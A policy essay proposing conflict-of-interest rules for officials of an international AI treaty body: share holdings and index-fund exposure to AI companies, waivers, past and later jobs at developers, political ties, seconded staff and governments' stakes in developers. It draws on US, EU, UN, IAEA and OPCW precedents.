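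The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit for cases from $5,000 to $15,000 and created the exemption for sector funds. An American official with $12,000 of Nvidia shares could therefore work on an inspection of Nvidia, but one with $20,000 could not. The second official could still help write a rule for all chip makers, because $20,000 is below the higher limit for general policies.

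A fund counts as diversified if it has no policy of concentrating its investments in one industry, one foreign country or the bonds of one American state. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of an Energy Department employee with $75,000 in a fund that specialises in utility companies. She cannot use the exemption for diversified funds in a matter affecting one of those companies, but she may ask for a waiver. The same limits would apply to a fund that specialised in AI companies.

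These exemptions do not override an agency's own ban. If a bank regulator forbids its staff to own bank shares and one of them buys $2,000 worth, the $15,000 exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations does not cover her. An AI treaty body should likewise combine a ban with an exemption, forbidding all direct holdings in listed developers and allowing small ones in unlisted suppliers. Nobody needs to own a particular developer's shares, and a total ban is easier to check because the ethics office doesn't have to value the holdings.

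The dollar limits also work badly for an international staff. If a $15,000 holding fell by 40 per cent, the official would lose $6,000. A former technology executive might not notice that, but it could be several months' pay for an expert lent by a poor country's government. A lower limit of around $5,000 on holdings in suppliers would be safer.

### A $300,000 index fund

An index fund buys shares in every company in a stock index, in proportion to each company's market value. Suppose an official has $300,000 of retirement savings in a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The table uses approximate index weights from the end of 2025.

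| Company | Share of the fund | Official's indirect holding |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8% | $24,000 |
| Apple | 7% | $21,000 |
| Microsoft | 6% | $18,000 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 5.5% | $16,500 |
| Amazon | 4% | $12,000 |
| Broadcom | 3% | $9,000 |
| Meta | 2.5% | $7,500 |
| Total | 36% | $108,000 |

Over a third of this supposedly diversified fund was in seven companies that train AI models or supply those that do. If she owned the same shares directly, four of the holdings would exceed the American limit for working on a case, and the total would be more than twice the limit for working on a general policy. American rules set no limit here because she owns the shares through a fund. The seven companies' combined percentage of the fund changes with the market, and Anthropic's listing could increase the fund's AI holdings once the company joins the index.

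The exemption still works fairly well for cases about one developer. If a violation finding cut Alphabet's share price by 40 per cent, she would lose $6,600, or about 2 per cent of her savings. If a finding against Anthropic cut the share prices of Amazon and Alphabet, which own large stakes in it, by 3 per cent, she would lose about $855.

Threshold decisions are different because they can affect all seven companies at once. A much stricter training limit might cut their share prices by 20 per cent, which would cost her $21,600. If such companies made up half the fund, the loss would be $30,000. Most of her colleagues would probably have similar savings, and so the same reason to prefer a looser limit. Recusal could not solve this, because it might leave nobody to do the work.

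A complete ban on index funds would be a poor rule because it would force every accountant and translator to rearrange an ordinary pension, and officials' homes and jobs would still depend on the wider economy. A rule that listed every investor with a tenth of its assets in developers would unintentionally cover most American index funds, so the annex should exempt them explicitly.

The exemption should be narrower for the director-general and the staff who prepare threshold proposals. They could hold up to $50,000 of AI company shares through funds. On these weights, they would reach that limit with about $139,000 in an ordinary S&P 500 fund. Above that, they would have to switch, for example to an equal-weight fund, which puts the same amount into each of the 500 companies. Such a fund would hold only about 1.4 per cent in these seven, or $4,200 of the official's $300,000. Switching costs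 little apart from any tax, and she would still own a broad share of the economy.

Careful officials also tend to buy index funds. Burgum put some money into S&P 500 funds in February 2025, in the same weeks that he was selling Microsoft shares. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology policy, holds $50,001 to $100,000 of a fund that covers the whole American stock market, according to ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*. Holding such funds is sensible for most jobs, and the treaty body should encourage it.

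### Who may grant a waiver

A waiver lets a particular official act despite an interest that the rules would otherwise forbid. American agencies have issued more than 250 waivers since President Trump took office in January 2025, according to NOTUS's *"Huge Red Flag"*. The usual test is whether the interest is substantial enough to be likely to affect the official's work.

David Sacks, a venture investor who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received two waivers in 2025 that let him keep some of his investments. The White House judged those investments not substantial enough to affect his work. According to the first waiver, he and his investment firm had sold more than $200 million of other holdings related to cryptocurrency, at least $85 million of which was his. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that he had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of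 them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money.

His waivers covered whole fields of policy. Asking an adviser on AI to recuse himself from AI would make little sense, so the White House had to choose between a broad waiver and a different adviser. A treaty body considering a candidate for director-general with a large venture portfolio would face the same choice, and it should hire someone else.

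The waiver that NOTUS found was much narrower, covering only requests for documents or information. On 28 May 2026 the SEC allowed an investigator in its inspector general's office to keep shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which made up 10 per cent of the investigator's assets other than real estate. The investigator would probably have to send the companies subpoenas for records about their users. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) said the companies were "being probed", but NOTUS reported that the investigation was into an unrelated party. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the SEC should have made the investigator sell the shares or given the work to someone else.

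The limits on this waiver were sensible, since a request for user records would hardly move Microsoft's share price. The procedure was worse, because the SEC's head of human resources signed the waiver even though the inspector general's office scrutinises the SEC, including its human resources department. The investigator's name and post were also redacted from the published copy, and without the name outsiders cannot check whether the investigator stayed within the waiver. NOTUS found no other waiver in the government's database with these details redacted. The SEC's ethics counsel said that agencies may redact information exempt from disclosure, and the agency's spokesperson declined to comment.

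An independent ethics officer at an AI treaty body should decide waivers for staff, inspectors and experts. The council should decide waivers for the director-general, on the ethics officer's advice. An official's manager should have no say, because a manager facing a deadline has a reason to favor a waiver that gets the work done.

The test for a waiver should be stricter than the American one. Judging an interest by its share of an official's wealth favours the rich, since $1 million of shares may be a trivial part of a large fortune. The ethics officer should instead ask whether the official is unable to dispose of the interest, whether anyone else could do the work, and how much money the official could gain or lose from the decision. A chip engineer whose husband has unvested stock in a developer would be a good candidate for a waiver. He cannot sell the stock, and the treaty body cannot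 make him resign, but she could safely work on cases about other companies. No waiver should let anyone work on a threshold, or on a violation finding against a company they part-own.

The treaty body should publish each waiver before it takes effect, with the official's name and post, the type and approximate value of the interest, the work the waiver covers and the reasons for granting it. If publication would reveal a secret inquiry, the body could withhold the developer's name until inspectors arrived. Each waiver should expire after six months, so that a temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent. The power to grant waivers has to be in the treaty, because a staff rule could not permit what the treaty forbids.

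For example, the treaty could say, "Officials shall dispose of their financial interests in developers before they receive confidential information. If the Agency lists a developer after that, officials shall dispose of their interests in it on dates that the Ethics Officer sets. Officials shall never trade or bet on confidential information. The Annex may exempt diversified funds, but shall limit that exemption for the Director-General and for staff who prepare decisions on thresholds. The Ethics Officer, or the Council in the Director-General's case, may waive this Article only for an interest that the official cannot dispose of, and only after publishing the official's name and the reasons. No waiver may cover a threshold decision or a finding against a developer in which the official has an interest."

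## Past, present and later work for AI developers

Selling shares in an AI developer does not remove an official's history of working there or her hope of returning. The rules therefore have to cover officials' work before, during and after their service. A treaty body can be less strict about past jobs than about current or future ones, because a past job usually no longer pays the official.

### Jobs, research and free access during service

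No official should hold a job, board seat or advisory post at a developer while serving, even an unpaid one. A scientist on a developer's safety board may get early access to its models, and she will probably come to like the people who invite her. In Pham-Kanter's study of drug committees, seats like this were associated with the strongest bias. A single unpaid lecture at a developer's office is harmless enough to allow with permission.

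Joint research is harder to ban, because an agency can depend on it for access to the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government office that tests frontier models, works through agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that these agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. An office that relies on such agreements has a reason not to annoy the developers. A treaty can remove that reason by legally requiring developers to provide access. Where joint research is still useful, the treaty body should sign the agreement itself, publish it and give the developer no veto over the results. Anyone who writes a paper with a developer's staff should stay off that developer's cases for a year afterwards.

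Free access to models can also be a gift. A personal $200-a-month subscription is worth $2,400 a year, which is unlikely to sway many inspectors. But an outside expert whose university group relies on $300,000 of donated computing credits would find it awkward to rule against the donor. The treaty body should own every account its staff use for testing, and treat donated credits as it would a research grant.

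Officials will also get job offers while they serve. American officials who are negotiating for a job must stay out of matters that affect the possible employer. A treaty body could require officials to report any approach from a developer within three days and to step aside from its cases at once. That would not be enough, because much of the favouritism would come before any approach was made. Tabakovic and Wollmann found patent examiners lenient even towards firms that merely might have hired them.

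### The Pharma Mar case

All these rules rely on a shared understanding of what working for a company means, a question the European Union spent years in court over. In 2018, the European Commission followed the European Medicines Agency's advice and refused to let PharmaMar, a Spanish drug company, sell Aplidin, a treatment for a blood cancer. PharmaMar sued, partly because experts on one of the agency's advisory groups worked for a university hospital.

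The agency's rules kept current employees of pharmaceutical companies out of such groups. The hospital in this case controlled a cell-therapy centre that was arguably a pharmaceutical company. In 2020 the EU's General Court treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company because of the centre, and annulled the refusal. Germany and Estonia appealed, and in June 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling and sent the case back. It held that working for a university hospital did not amount to working for a pharmaceutical company. The General Court's broader reading would have threatened the supply of medical experts, because so many of them work at university hospitals.

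Even that did not settle the matter, because one of the experts had also worked on possible rivals to Aplidin, and in March 2024 the Court of Justice took a strict view of such work in a case about a different drug. The Commission then withdrew its refusal of Aplidin, six years after issuing it, and reopened the question. An AI developer facing a violation finding would welcome a similar delay.

Universities would cause the same trouble under an AI treaty. Suppose one department trains a model large enough that it must be reported to the treaty body. If the whole university counts as the developer, the treaty body cannot consult the university's historians or its medical school. If nobody at the university counts, the head of the department could sit on the committee that judges her department's model. It would be better to exclude only people who work in the unit that trains models, supervise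 it, or depend on its money. That would exclude the head of the department and the university's president, but not the historians.

Money can also reach officials through intermediaries. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, then a senior White House adviser, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University to help write AI policy. Both had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some critics called this a conflict of interest. But neither man worked for Anthropic, which was new and had no product on sale when Matheny joined the White House in March 2021. Treating such a link as a job would stretch the word "work" too far. An official with such a link should declare it, and recuse herself if the funder can influence her pay or research.

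### How long ago must the work have ended?

The closest AI precedent is the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. It would create a federal agency to issue permits for powerful AI systems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *RTFB*, nobody senior in the agency could own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory within the previous three years. For three years after leaving the agency, they could not lobby and could accept only "reasonable compensation". Mowshowitz disliked the revolving door but worried that these terms were too harsh.

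The bill's permit system is a good reason for the harsh terms. Officials would score each application partly on the applicant's reputation and its willingness to carry out its plans. A former colleague could easily sway such loose judgements, and Mowshowitz himself feared that favoured insiders would get permits more easily.

A revised version, in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits. Auditors would then do much of the technical assessment. A limit that applied only to senior officials would not cover them, so their contracts would need employment rules too.

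The sponsors' summary of the American bill to ban superintelligence includes no comparable terms. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise a board of AI experts to give the new department "independent scientific and technical advice", but they don't say where those experts may have worked. The board would matter a good deal because the bill would require developers to submit their plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). General federal ethics law would presumably apply to the department's staff, but it was not written for an industry this small.

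The bill also shows why a hiring rule should not depend on whether a recruit has worked on a prohibited model. It would ban any system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can do this. If they are right, engineers at the frontier laboratories are already building systems the bill would ban, and such a hiring rule would exclude nearly all of them for work that was legal when they did it.

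AI changes a lot in three years. In December 2026, a three-year rule would exclude everyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory since December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. An eligible recruit might therefore never have worked on such models at a frontier laboratory.

The rule would still have let some useful people serve. In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Paul Christiano would lead safety work at its new AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked to make models do what people intend, and had pioneered a training method that the industry adopted. He left OpenAI in early 2021, so he would have passed the three-year test by a few months.

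CAISI's recent turnover shows what can happen when nobody knows in advance which past jobs are acceptable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, reportedly lasted four days as director before the administration pushed him out. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) noted that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research non-profit, according to Fortune (2026). Fall also left soon after starting, as The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports. Whatever the real reason for removing Burns, a published rule would have told him and the department, before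 he took the job, whether his work at Anthropic disqualified him.

A three-year wait after leaving an AI developer makes sense for the treaty body's director-general and heads of divisions, because they need judgement more than recent engineering experience and recusal works badly in such posts. Technical staff should face no waiting period, but they should stay off their former employer's cases for two years and never judge a model they helped to build. The American recusal period for former employers is generally one year, but a model could easily take longer than that to come before the treaty body. No study shows that two years is the right number, but the little evidence on past jobs, from deHaan and colleagues' check on SEC lawyers, is fairly reassuring.

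A past job counts as over only if the recruit has no remaining ties to it. Some engineers will be on leave with a right to return, and the treaty body should make them resign. Others may have signed away the right to criticise their employer. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers told departing staff that they could lose their vested equity unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. An inspector bound by such a promise could hardly write an honest report on the company, so states should make these promises unenforceable against anyone working for the treaty body.

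### Can the treaty body manage without former insiders?

People who want few restrictions say that only someone who has run a frontier training project knows where to look for a hidden one. Such a person can tell whether a gap in the logs is an ordinary hardware failure or a week of unrecorded training. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it would be odd to count that against him. An agency without people like him would have to ask the developers what their own records meant, which might give the developers more influence than hiring a few of their former employees would.

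The other side replies that former employees have friends at the company as well as useful knowledge, and that they may share its view of which risks are serious. Much of an inspector's work, such as counting chips or checking a power meter, can also be taught to people who have never worked at an AI developer. The IAEA recruits physicists, chemists and engineers and trains them as inspectors over several months, and few of them have ever designed a weapon.

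A treaty body would probably need people who had worked for AI developers to help with threshold proposals and the hardest violation cases, but it could do most routine inspections without them. The IAEA had a similar need when it had to dismantle Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1990s. It borrowed specialists from states that had built such weapons, because its ordinary inspectors could not interpret everything they found. Limiting former insiders to this work would reduce the conflict-of-interest problem, since the body would have to watch the ties of perhaps a few dozen people closely.

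Higher pay is the most obvious remedy, but a weak one. Mowshowitz notes that the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would let the agency it creates pay 150 per cent of base pay in many posts, and thinks the agency would need this to hire well. Suppose that raises an engineer's salary from $160,000 to $240,000 while a developer offers her $1 million. The raise closes less than a tenth of the gap, though it might still persuade someone who already wants to do the work but has a mortgage to pay.

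Narrowing the duties of officials who used to work for a developer would do more to prevent conflicts of interest. A former employee can explain how a developer stores its training records without deciding whether the records prove a violation. The treaty body could give that decision to someone who has never worked for a developer and can question the former employee.

A team drawn from several developers can keep working when some members have a conflict. If a unit has twelve specialists, two from each of six developers, a case involving one of those developers requires two people to step aside and leaves ten. A three-year bar on hiring former developer staff might have excluded all twelve. But the remaining ten all come from the developer's competitors, and some may be too eager to find fault. At least half of any team should therefore have no history with a developer, and no two members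 should come from the same one.

### From government to AI companies

Officials also now routinely leave government to work for AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, after the institute had agreed to test Anthropic's models. American law restricts how former officials may deal with the government on a new employer's behalf, but it rarely stops them from taking the job.

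Rishi Sunak was given more explicit conditions. As British prime minister he hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and founded the country's AI Safety Institute, which later became the AI Security Institute. In October 2025, while still a member of Parliament, he became a part-time adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the British government for the companies, or advise them on its contracts, until July 2026, two years after he left office. It also told him not to use privileged information. Sunak said he would give the pay to charity. The committee had no power to punish him if he ignored its conditions, and the government abolished it within days of their publication.

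Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. The French transparency authority let him open a consultancy on condition that he did not lobby his former colleagues and departments for three years. In 2023 he helped found Mistral, which became France's leading AI developer. His firm paid about €176 for shares that French newspapers valued at about €23 million by December. He also argued publicly against strict European rules for general-purpose models, and sat on a committee that advised the French government on AI. No authority is known to have found that he broke his conditions, which allowed him to own part of the company and campaign publicly for its interests.

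Most existing rules resemble the ones that Sunak and O faced, in that they limit contacts more than jobs.

| Rule | What it restricts | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Representing others in cases the official worked on | For life |
| US federal law, senior officials | Lobbying their former agency | One year |
| US law, senior bank examiners | Taking pay from a bank they examined | One year |
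| British rules for ministers | Lobbying the government | Two years |
| French rules for ministers | Private jobs, which an authority may refuse or limit | Three years |
| European Commissioners | Lobbying the Commission on their former area | Two years |
| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 | Lobbying, with a limit on pay | Three years |

A lobbying ban prevents a former official from selling her contacts. It does little to stop her from favouring a developer while in office, because the developer can still reward her later with a job that involves no lobbying. The rule for bank examiners suits a treaty body better, because a bank examiner, like an AI inspector, goes into a company, reads its confidential records and writes a report that can cost it a lot of money.

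Staff who worked on thresholds, inspections or violation findings should wait one year after leaving before working for any developer. They should wait two years if they handled that developer's case, whatever the outcome, or if the treaty body has found the developer in violation. The director-general handles every developer's affairs, so she should wait two years before working for any of them. Translators and accountants who never saw a case file need no cooling-off period. Everyone else should be barred from lobbying the treaty body for three years. The ban should also cover lobbying member governments, because they cast the votes.

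A waiting period makes a secret bargain between a developer and an official riskier, because the developer's plans may change before it can hire her and neither side can enforce the promise. A patient developer could still hire her when the period ends and add a bonus for the wait. The delay also gives confidential information time to go out of date. Without handing over any documents, a former analyst could do damage by advising her new employer to avoid the one arrangement of chips that the treaty body's monitoring software detects reliably. The ban on using confidential information should never expire, but it is nearly impossible to police, and a year would at least give the treaty body time to change its software.

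Cooling-off periods can make recruitment harder. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied the American one-year limit on lobbying, which applies to officials above a certain salary. Many officials' pay clustered just below that threshold, and in the agencies with the strongest ties to well-paid industries, 32 per cent of regulators gave up about 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay under it. People who will take a pay cut to avoid a limit on lobbying might well refuse a post that ends with a year's ban on working in their own field.

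The treaty body should therefore pay them for the year. AI companies already do something similar. Google DeepMind, for example, has kept some of its British staff on salary for up to a year to stop them from joining a competitor. If 40 officials with an average salary of $180,000 left for developers each year, the payments would total $7.2 million, less than 2 per cent of a budget the size of the IAEA's. An engineer with a $1 million offer would still lose $820,000 by waiting, so some good candidates will turn the job down. Losing them is acceptable for the few dozen posts that decide cases, but not for the whole staff.

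Payment also gives the treaty body some leverage over former officials, whom it can no longer dismiss, because it can stop paying anyone who breaks the rule. But this threat is weak compared with the salary a developer can offer. States should therefore forbid developers from hiring former officials during their cooling-off periods, which puts the duty on companies that the treaty already regulates.

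Outside experts and delegates need lighter restrictions. An expert who advises for three weeks a year cannot give up her whole field for the next twelve months, so she should only have to avoid working for the developers whose cases she handled.

For example, the treaty could say, "No official shall work for a developer, paid or unpaid, while in office, or judge a former employer within two years of leaving it. An official who took part in decisions on developers shall not work for any developer for one year after leaving office. This period shall be two years for the Director-General, and for any other such official who seeks to work for a developer that was found in violation or whose case the official handled. The Annex may set shorter limits for representatives and outside experts. The Agency shall pay its former staff during these periods, and each Party shall forbid developers to employ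 them."

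## Political affiliation and loyalty to governments

A treaty body should restrict what an official does for a party or a government, but not what she believes. She can't sell her nationality or political opinions as she can her shares in a developer, and leaving a party would not change how she thinks. The law in many countries also protects political opinion and party membership.

Governments also expect international organisations to include their own nationals. Under Article 101 of the United Nations Charter, competence and integrity come first in hiring, but the UN must also recruit from as many parts of the world as possible. The IAEA's statute also takes members' contributions to the agency into account, which gives the biggest contributors an argument for more posts. When the UN appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries,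 wanted both selection on merit and regional diversity. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. A treaty body that rejected every government's candidate would probably lose governments' support.

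### Which political ties to restrict

The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* are a good starting point. The General Assembly approved a revised version, effective 1 January 2026, according to *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System*, a notice from FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations. *Human Resources questions* (2025), from the International Training Centre of the ILO, explains that the revision began in 2022 and added material on social media and other subjects. The table compares the Standards with rules that would suit an AI treaty body's staff.

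| Political tie | UN standards | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Allowed | Allow |
| Party membership | Generally allowed if the party's views and members' obligations fit the oath of service | Allow, with a written promise to take no orders from the party |
| Party office | Not mentioned by name | Resign before starting work |
| Public office | Officials should not stand for it or hold it | Ban |
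| Campaign work | No fundraising, articles, speeches or press statements | Ban, paid or unpaid |
| Donations | No rule on giving | Allow membership fees, ban larger gifts |
| Government employment | Allowed for lent staff, who must act independently | Keep off cases in which that government has a stake |
| Government instructions | Banned | Ban, and report any attempt |

A ban on party membership would affect candidates from some countries much more than others. China's Communist Party has about 100 million members, including many senior scientists, while an American researcher can support a party all her life without joining it. But Chinese party members have a duty to carry out the party's decisions, which could conflict with their duty to the treaty body. A written promise to take no orders is hard to check, though it would give the body clear grounds for dismissal if an order were discovered.

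Party officers and campaign workers are simpler cases, because their job is to help the party win. Campaign work can also connect an official to an AI developer. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Someone who had just run such a candidate's campaign might hope for money from the same donors next time, even if she had never worked for OpenAI. She should stay off OpenAI's cases for two years, as a former employee would.

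These limits need not stop officials from having opinions. In 2026, during the contest to become the next UN secretary-general, a UN circular advised staff about political activity. The circular cited a regulation, quoted by Inter Press Service, under which staff members' political convictions "remain inviolable" but must not adversely affect their duties.

### The ban on government instructions

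Article 100 of the UN Charter bars the secretary-general and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority, and commits member states not to try to influence them. The IAEA's statute contains both rules and extends the ban on instructions to "any source external to the Agency", which would plainly cover a company. The IAEA's director-general also swears not to seek or accept such instructions. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on such instructions explicitly covers inspectors as well as other staff.

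An AI treaty should forbid officials to take instructions from governments and forbid governments to give them. Without the second rule, a minister who phoned an inspector with instructions would not break the treaty, although the inspector would break it by obeying. Under the UN standards, officials may not lobby governments for promotion, and governments should not intervene in anyone's career, even if nobody has asked them to. Officials also need permission to accept an honour or a valuable gift from a government.

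One UN standard bars international civil servants from criticising a government or trying to discredit it, although they may speak in support of their organisation's policies. This rule would fit an AI treaty body badly, because an inspector who reports that a ministry has hidden a cluster of chips will discredit that ministry. The treaty should make clear that the rule does not limit official reports.

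The ban cannot apply to council delegates, and it does little about staff who can guess what their government wants without hearing from it.

### Staff on loan

A government that lends an engineer to the treaty body rarely needs to instruct her, because she knows that in three years she will return to a ministry whose managers will choose her next post and may have followed her cases. Her dependence on them is a conflict of interest, much like the hope of a private job that seems to have made patent examiners lenient in Tabakovic and Wollmann's study.

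Under the UN standards, staff on loan from governments must be as independent as other staff, and governments should not unduly influence officials who are seeking government jobs. But a ministry can punish an official by passing her over for promotion, and it is almost impossible to prove that this was a punishment.

A government that lends an official to an international body may also control whether the official can stay there. Vladimir Yakimetz was a Soviet official on loan to the UN in New York when he applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983 and resigned from Soviet service. The UN let his contract expire that December, although his managers thought well of his work. The UN's staff tribunal upheld the decision, partly because the UN could not extend the loan without Soviet consent. In 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal error in the tribunal's ruling.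 An AI treaty body should let staff on loan apply for its permanent posts without their government's permission. Loan agreements should also guarantee these staff a job of at least the same grade when they go home.

Extra pay from a home government also makes an official dependent on that government. Under the salary scale proposed for 2026, base pay at P-4, a middle grade for UN professionals, started at about $86,000 net, before an adjustment for local living costs. A government might want to add $50,000 to persuade a good engineer to take the job, but it could stop paying as soon as she displeased it. Under the UN standards, staff should not accept such payments and governments should not offer them. An AI treaty body should make this a firm ban and pay its engineers more itself.

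Staff lent by governments should not work on any violation case about a developer in their home state, even if the case does not involve the agency that lent them, because the ISIA draft directs its penalties at states. They could still work on other countries' cases. The cooling-off period for jobs at developers should extend only to government jobs in state laboratories and ministries that own or run a developer, because extending it to every government job would end lending altogether.

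### When a government has a stake in the developer

Governments other than the developer's home state may also have a stake in the developer's success. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore invested in Anthropic in 2025, and MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi's government, invested in OpenAI in 2024. Governments are also customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

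Suppose a state fund owns 5 per cent of a developer worth $900 billion. If a violation finding cut the developer's value by 40 per cent, the state would lose $18 billion. An official from that state might lose nothing herself, so the limits on shareholding would not affect her, but her government would care a great deal about what she wrote. A government that was the developer's customer might care even more than one that owned shares. Its army, for example, could lose access to models it had built its planning around if the treaty body took the developer's chips.

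International tribunals have different rules on whether people may judge disputes involving their own countries. Citizens of the countries in a World Trade Organization dispute may not serve on the panel that hears it unless the parties agree. At the International Court of Justice, judges may hear cases involving their own countries, and a country with no judge on the court may appoint one for its case. The court does exclude any judge who has already acted as a lawyer or adviser in the dispute.

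A rule barring officials from cases that involve their own country would be a bad one for an AI treaty body, because so many of the people who understand American and Chinese models are American or Chinese. If eight of a unit's twenty specialists were American, the rule would remove all eight from every American case. A rule based on officials' actual links to governments might remove only two, those on loan from the US government. The nationality rule is easy to apply, though, and enforcing it doesn't require prying into officials' careers.

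Nationality is also a poor guide to who controls a person's career. Based on the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least 11 of the 40 members of the AI panel work wholly or partly outside the country the UN lists them under. A nationality rule would keep a Finnish professor at Cambridge off Finnish cases but let her judge a developer funded by the British government.

Nationality should matter only for signing the final report on an alleged violation. Other states would distrust a report clearing an American company if an American had signed it, however independent she was, and the treaty body could easily find another signatory.

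For everyone else below the council, the treaty should judge conflicts by an official's actual links to governments. An official should stay off a case if a government with a stake in the outcome employs her, has seconded her, pays her or is considering her for a job. The same should apply if she worked on that government's policy towards the developer in the previous two years. A public university should not count as part of the government unless a ministry directs its staff, because otherwise the rule would exclude many professors. States would have to report their shares in developers, and any loans, subsidies and large contracts, because officials may not know about them.

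Council delegates would all fail this test because governments employ them. The treaty can at least require a state to announce its stake before voting and bar its delegate from chairing the meeting. Requiring the state to abstain would be better in principle, but UN Security Council members have mostly ignored a similar rule in Article 27 of the UN Charter, which requires a member to abstain from some votes on disputes to which it is a party.

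### Ukraine's objection to a Russian nominee

A rule about officials' actual links to governments would affect disputes like the one over the UN's AI panel. The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Ukraine had supported the panel's creation but abstained from the vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, saying that the man's close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", raised a potential conflict of interest.

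The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the expert as Andrei Neznamov. The UN lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. ICT.Moscow (2020) described him as head of a Sberbank research centre for state bodies and co-author of Russia's national AI strategy. The Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank, which trains its own language models.

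Neither the UN's summary nor the Associated Press's report records a Russian reply. Russia voted for the list, and Neznamov joined the panel. Its members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

Ukraine's representative cited Neznamov's institutional ties and his job, which is the right kind of evidence, although Ukraine has been fighting a Russian invasion since 2022 and might have objected to any Russian. Neznamov's clearest tie is his job at a developer, but several other members also work for developers. Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Leslie Teo leads work on a large language model at AI Singapore, a national programme.

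These jobs do less harm on a panel that only writes scientific assessments. In an AI treaty body, the sector-wide bar would stop all six from voting on advice, regardless of nationality. If Neznamov left Sberbank but still chaired the national commission, he would need to recuse himself only from cases about Russian developers.

Private money has also raised doubts about the panel. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation into members' links with donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

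### How governments can misuse the rules

Rules about political loyalty have a bad history at the UN. In the early 1950s, American investigators accused US citizens on its staff of communist sympathies. Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed some who refused to answer questions about this, and in 1953 the UN's staff tribunal ruled in favour of 11 of them. That year the US government also began checking the loyalty of Americans seeking UN jobs, and it continued until a federal court ruled against the practice in 1986.

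A government that is party to an AI treaty could call an inspector a foreign sympathiser a week before her visit. She cannot disprove a claim that she likes the Chinese government the way she could disprove a claim that it pays her a salary. Anyone who objects to an official on political grounds should therefore have to identify a specific link, such as a job, a payment or an instruction.

A developer could also exploit the rules by selling small stakes to the sovereign wealth funds of six countries, which might disqualify all the staff those countries have lent. The best protection is to assign violation cases mainly to permanent staff, who do not depend on any of those governments.

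### The removal of José Bustani

A government can also remove an official it cannot instruct. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, its member states renewed his appointment by acclamation. On 28 February 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked him to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale.

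Bustani later gave a different explanation. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and, he believed, weakened the American case for war.

The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records that an American motion of no confidence failed in the organisation's Executive Council on 21 March. It received 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions, short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed Bustani with immediate effect on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the vote passed with the support of just under half of the states taking part. The decision gave no reason except a lack of confidence in him.

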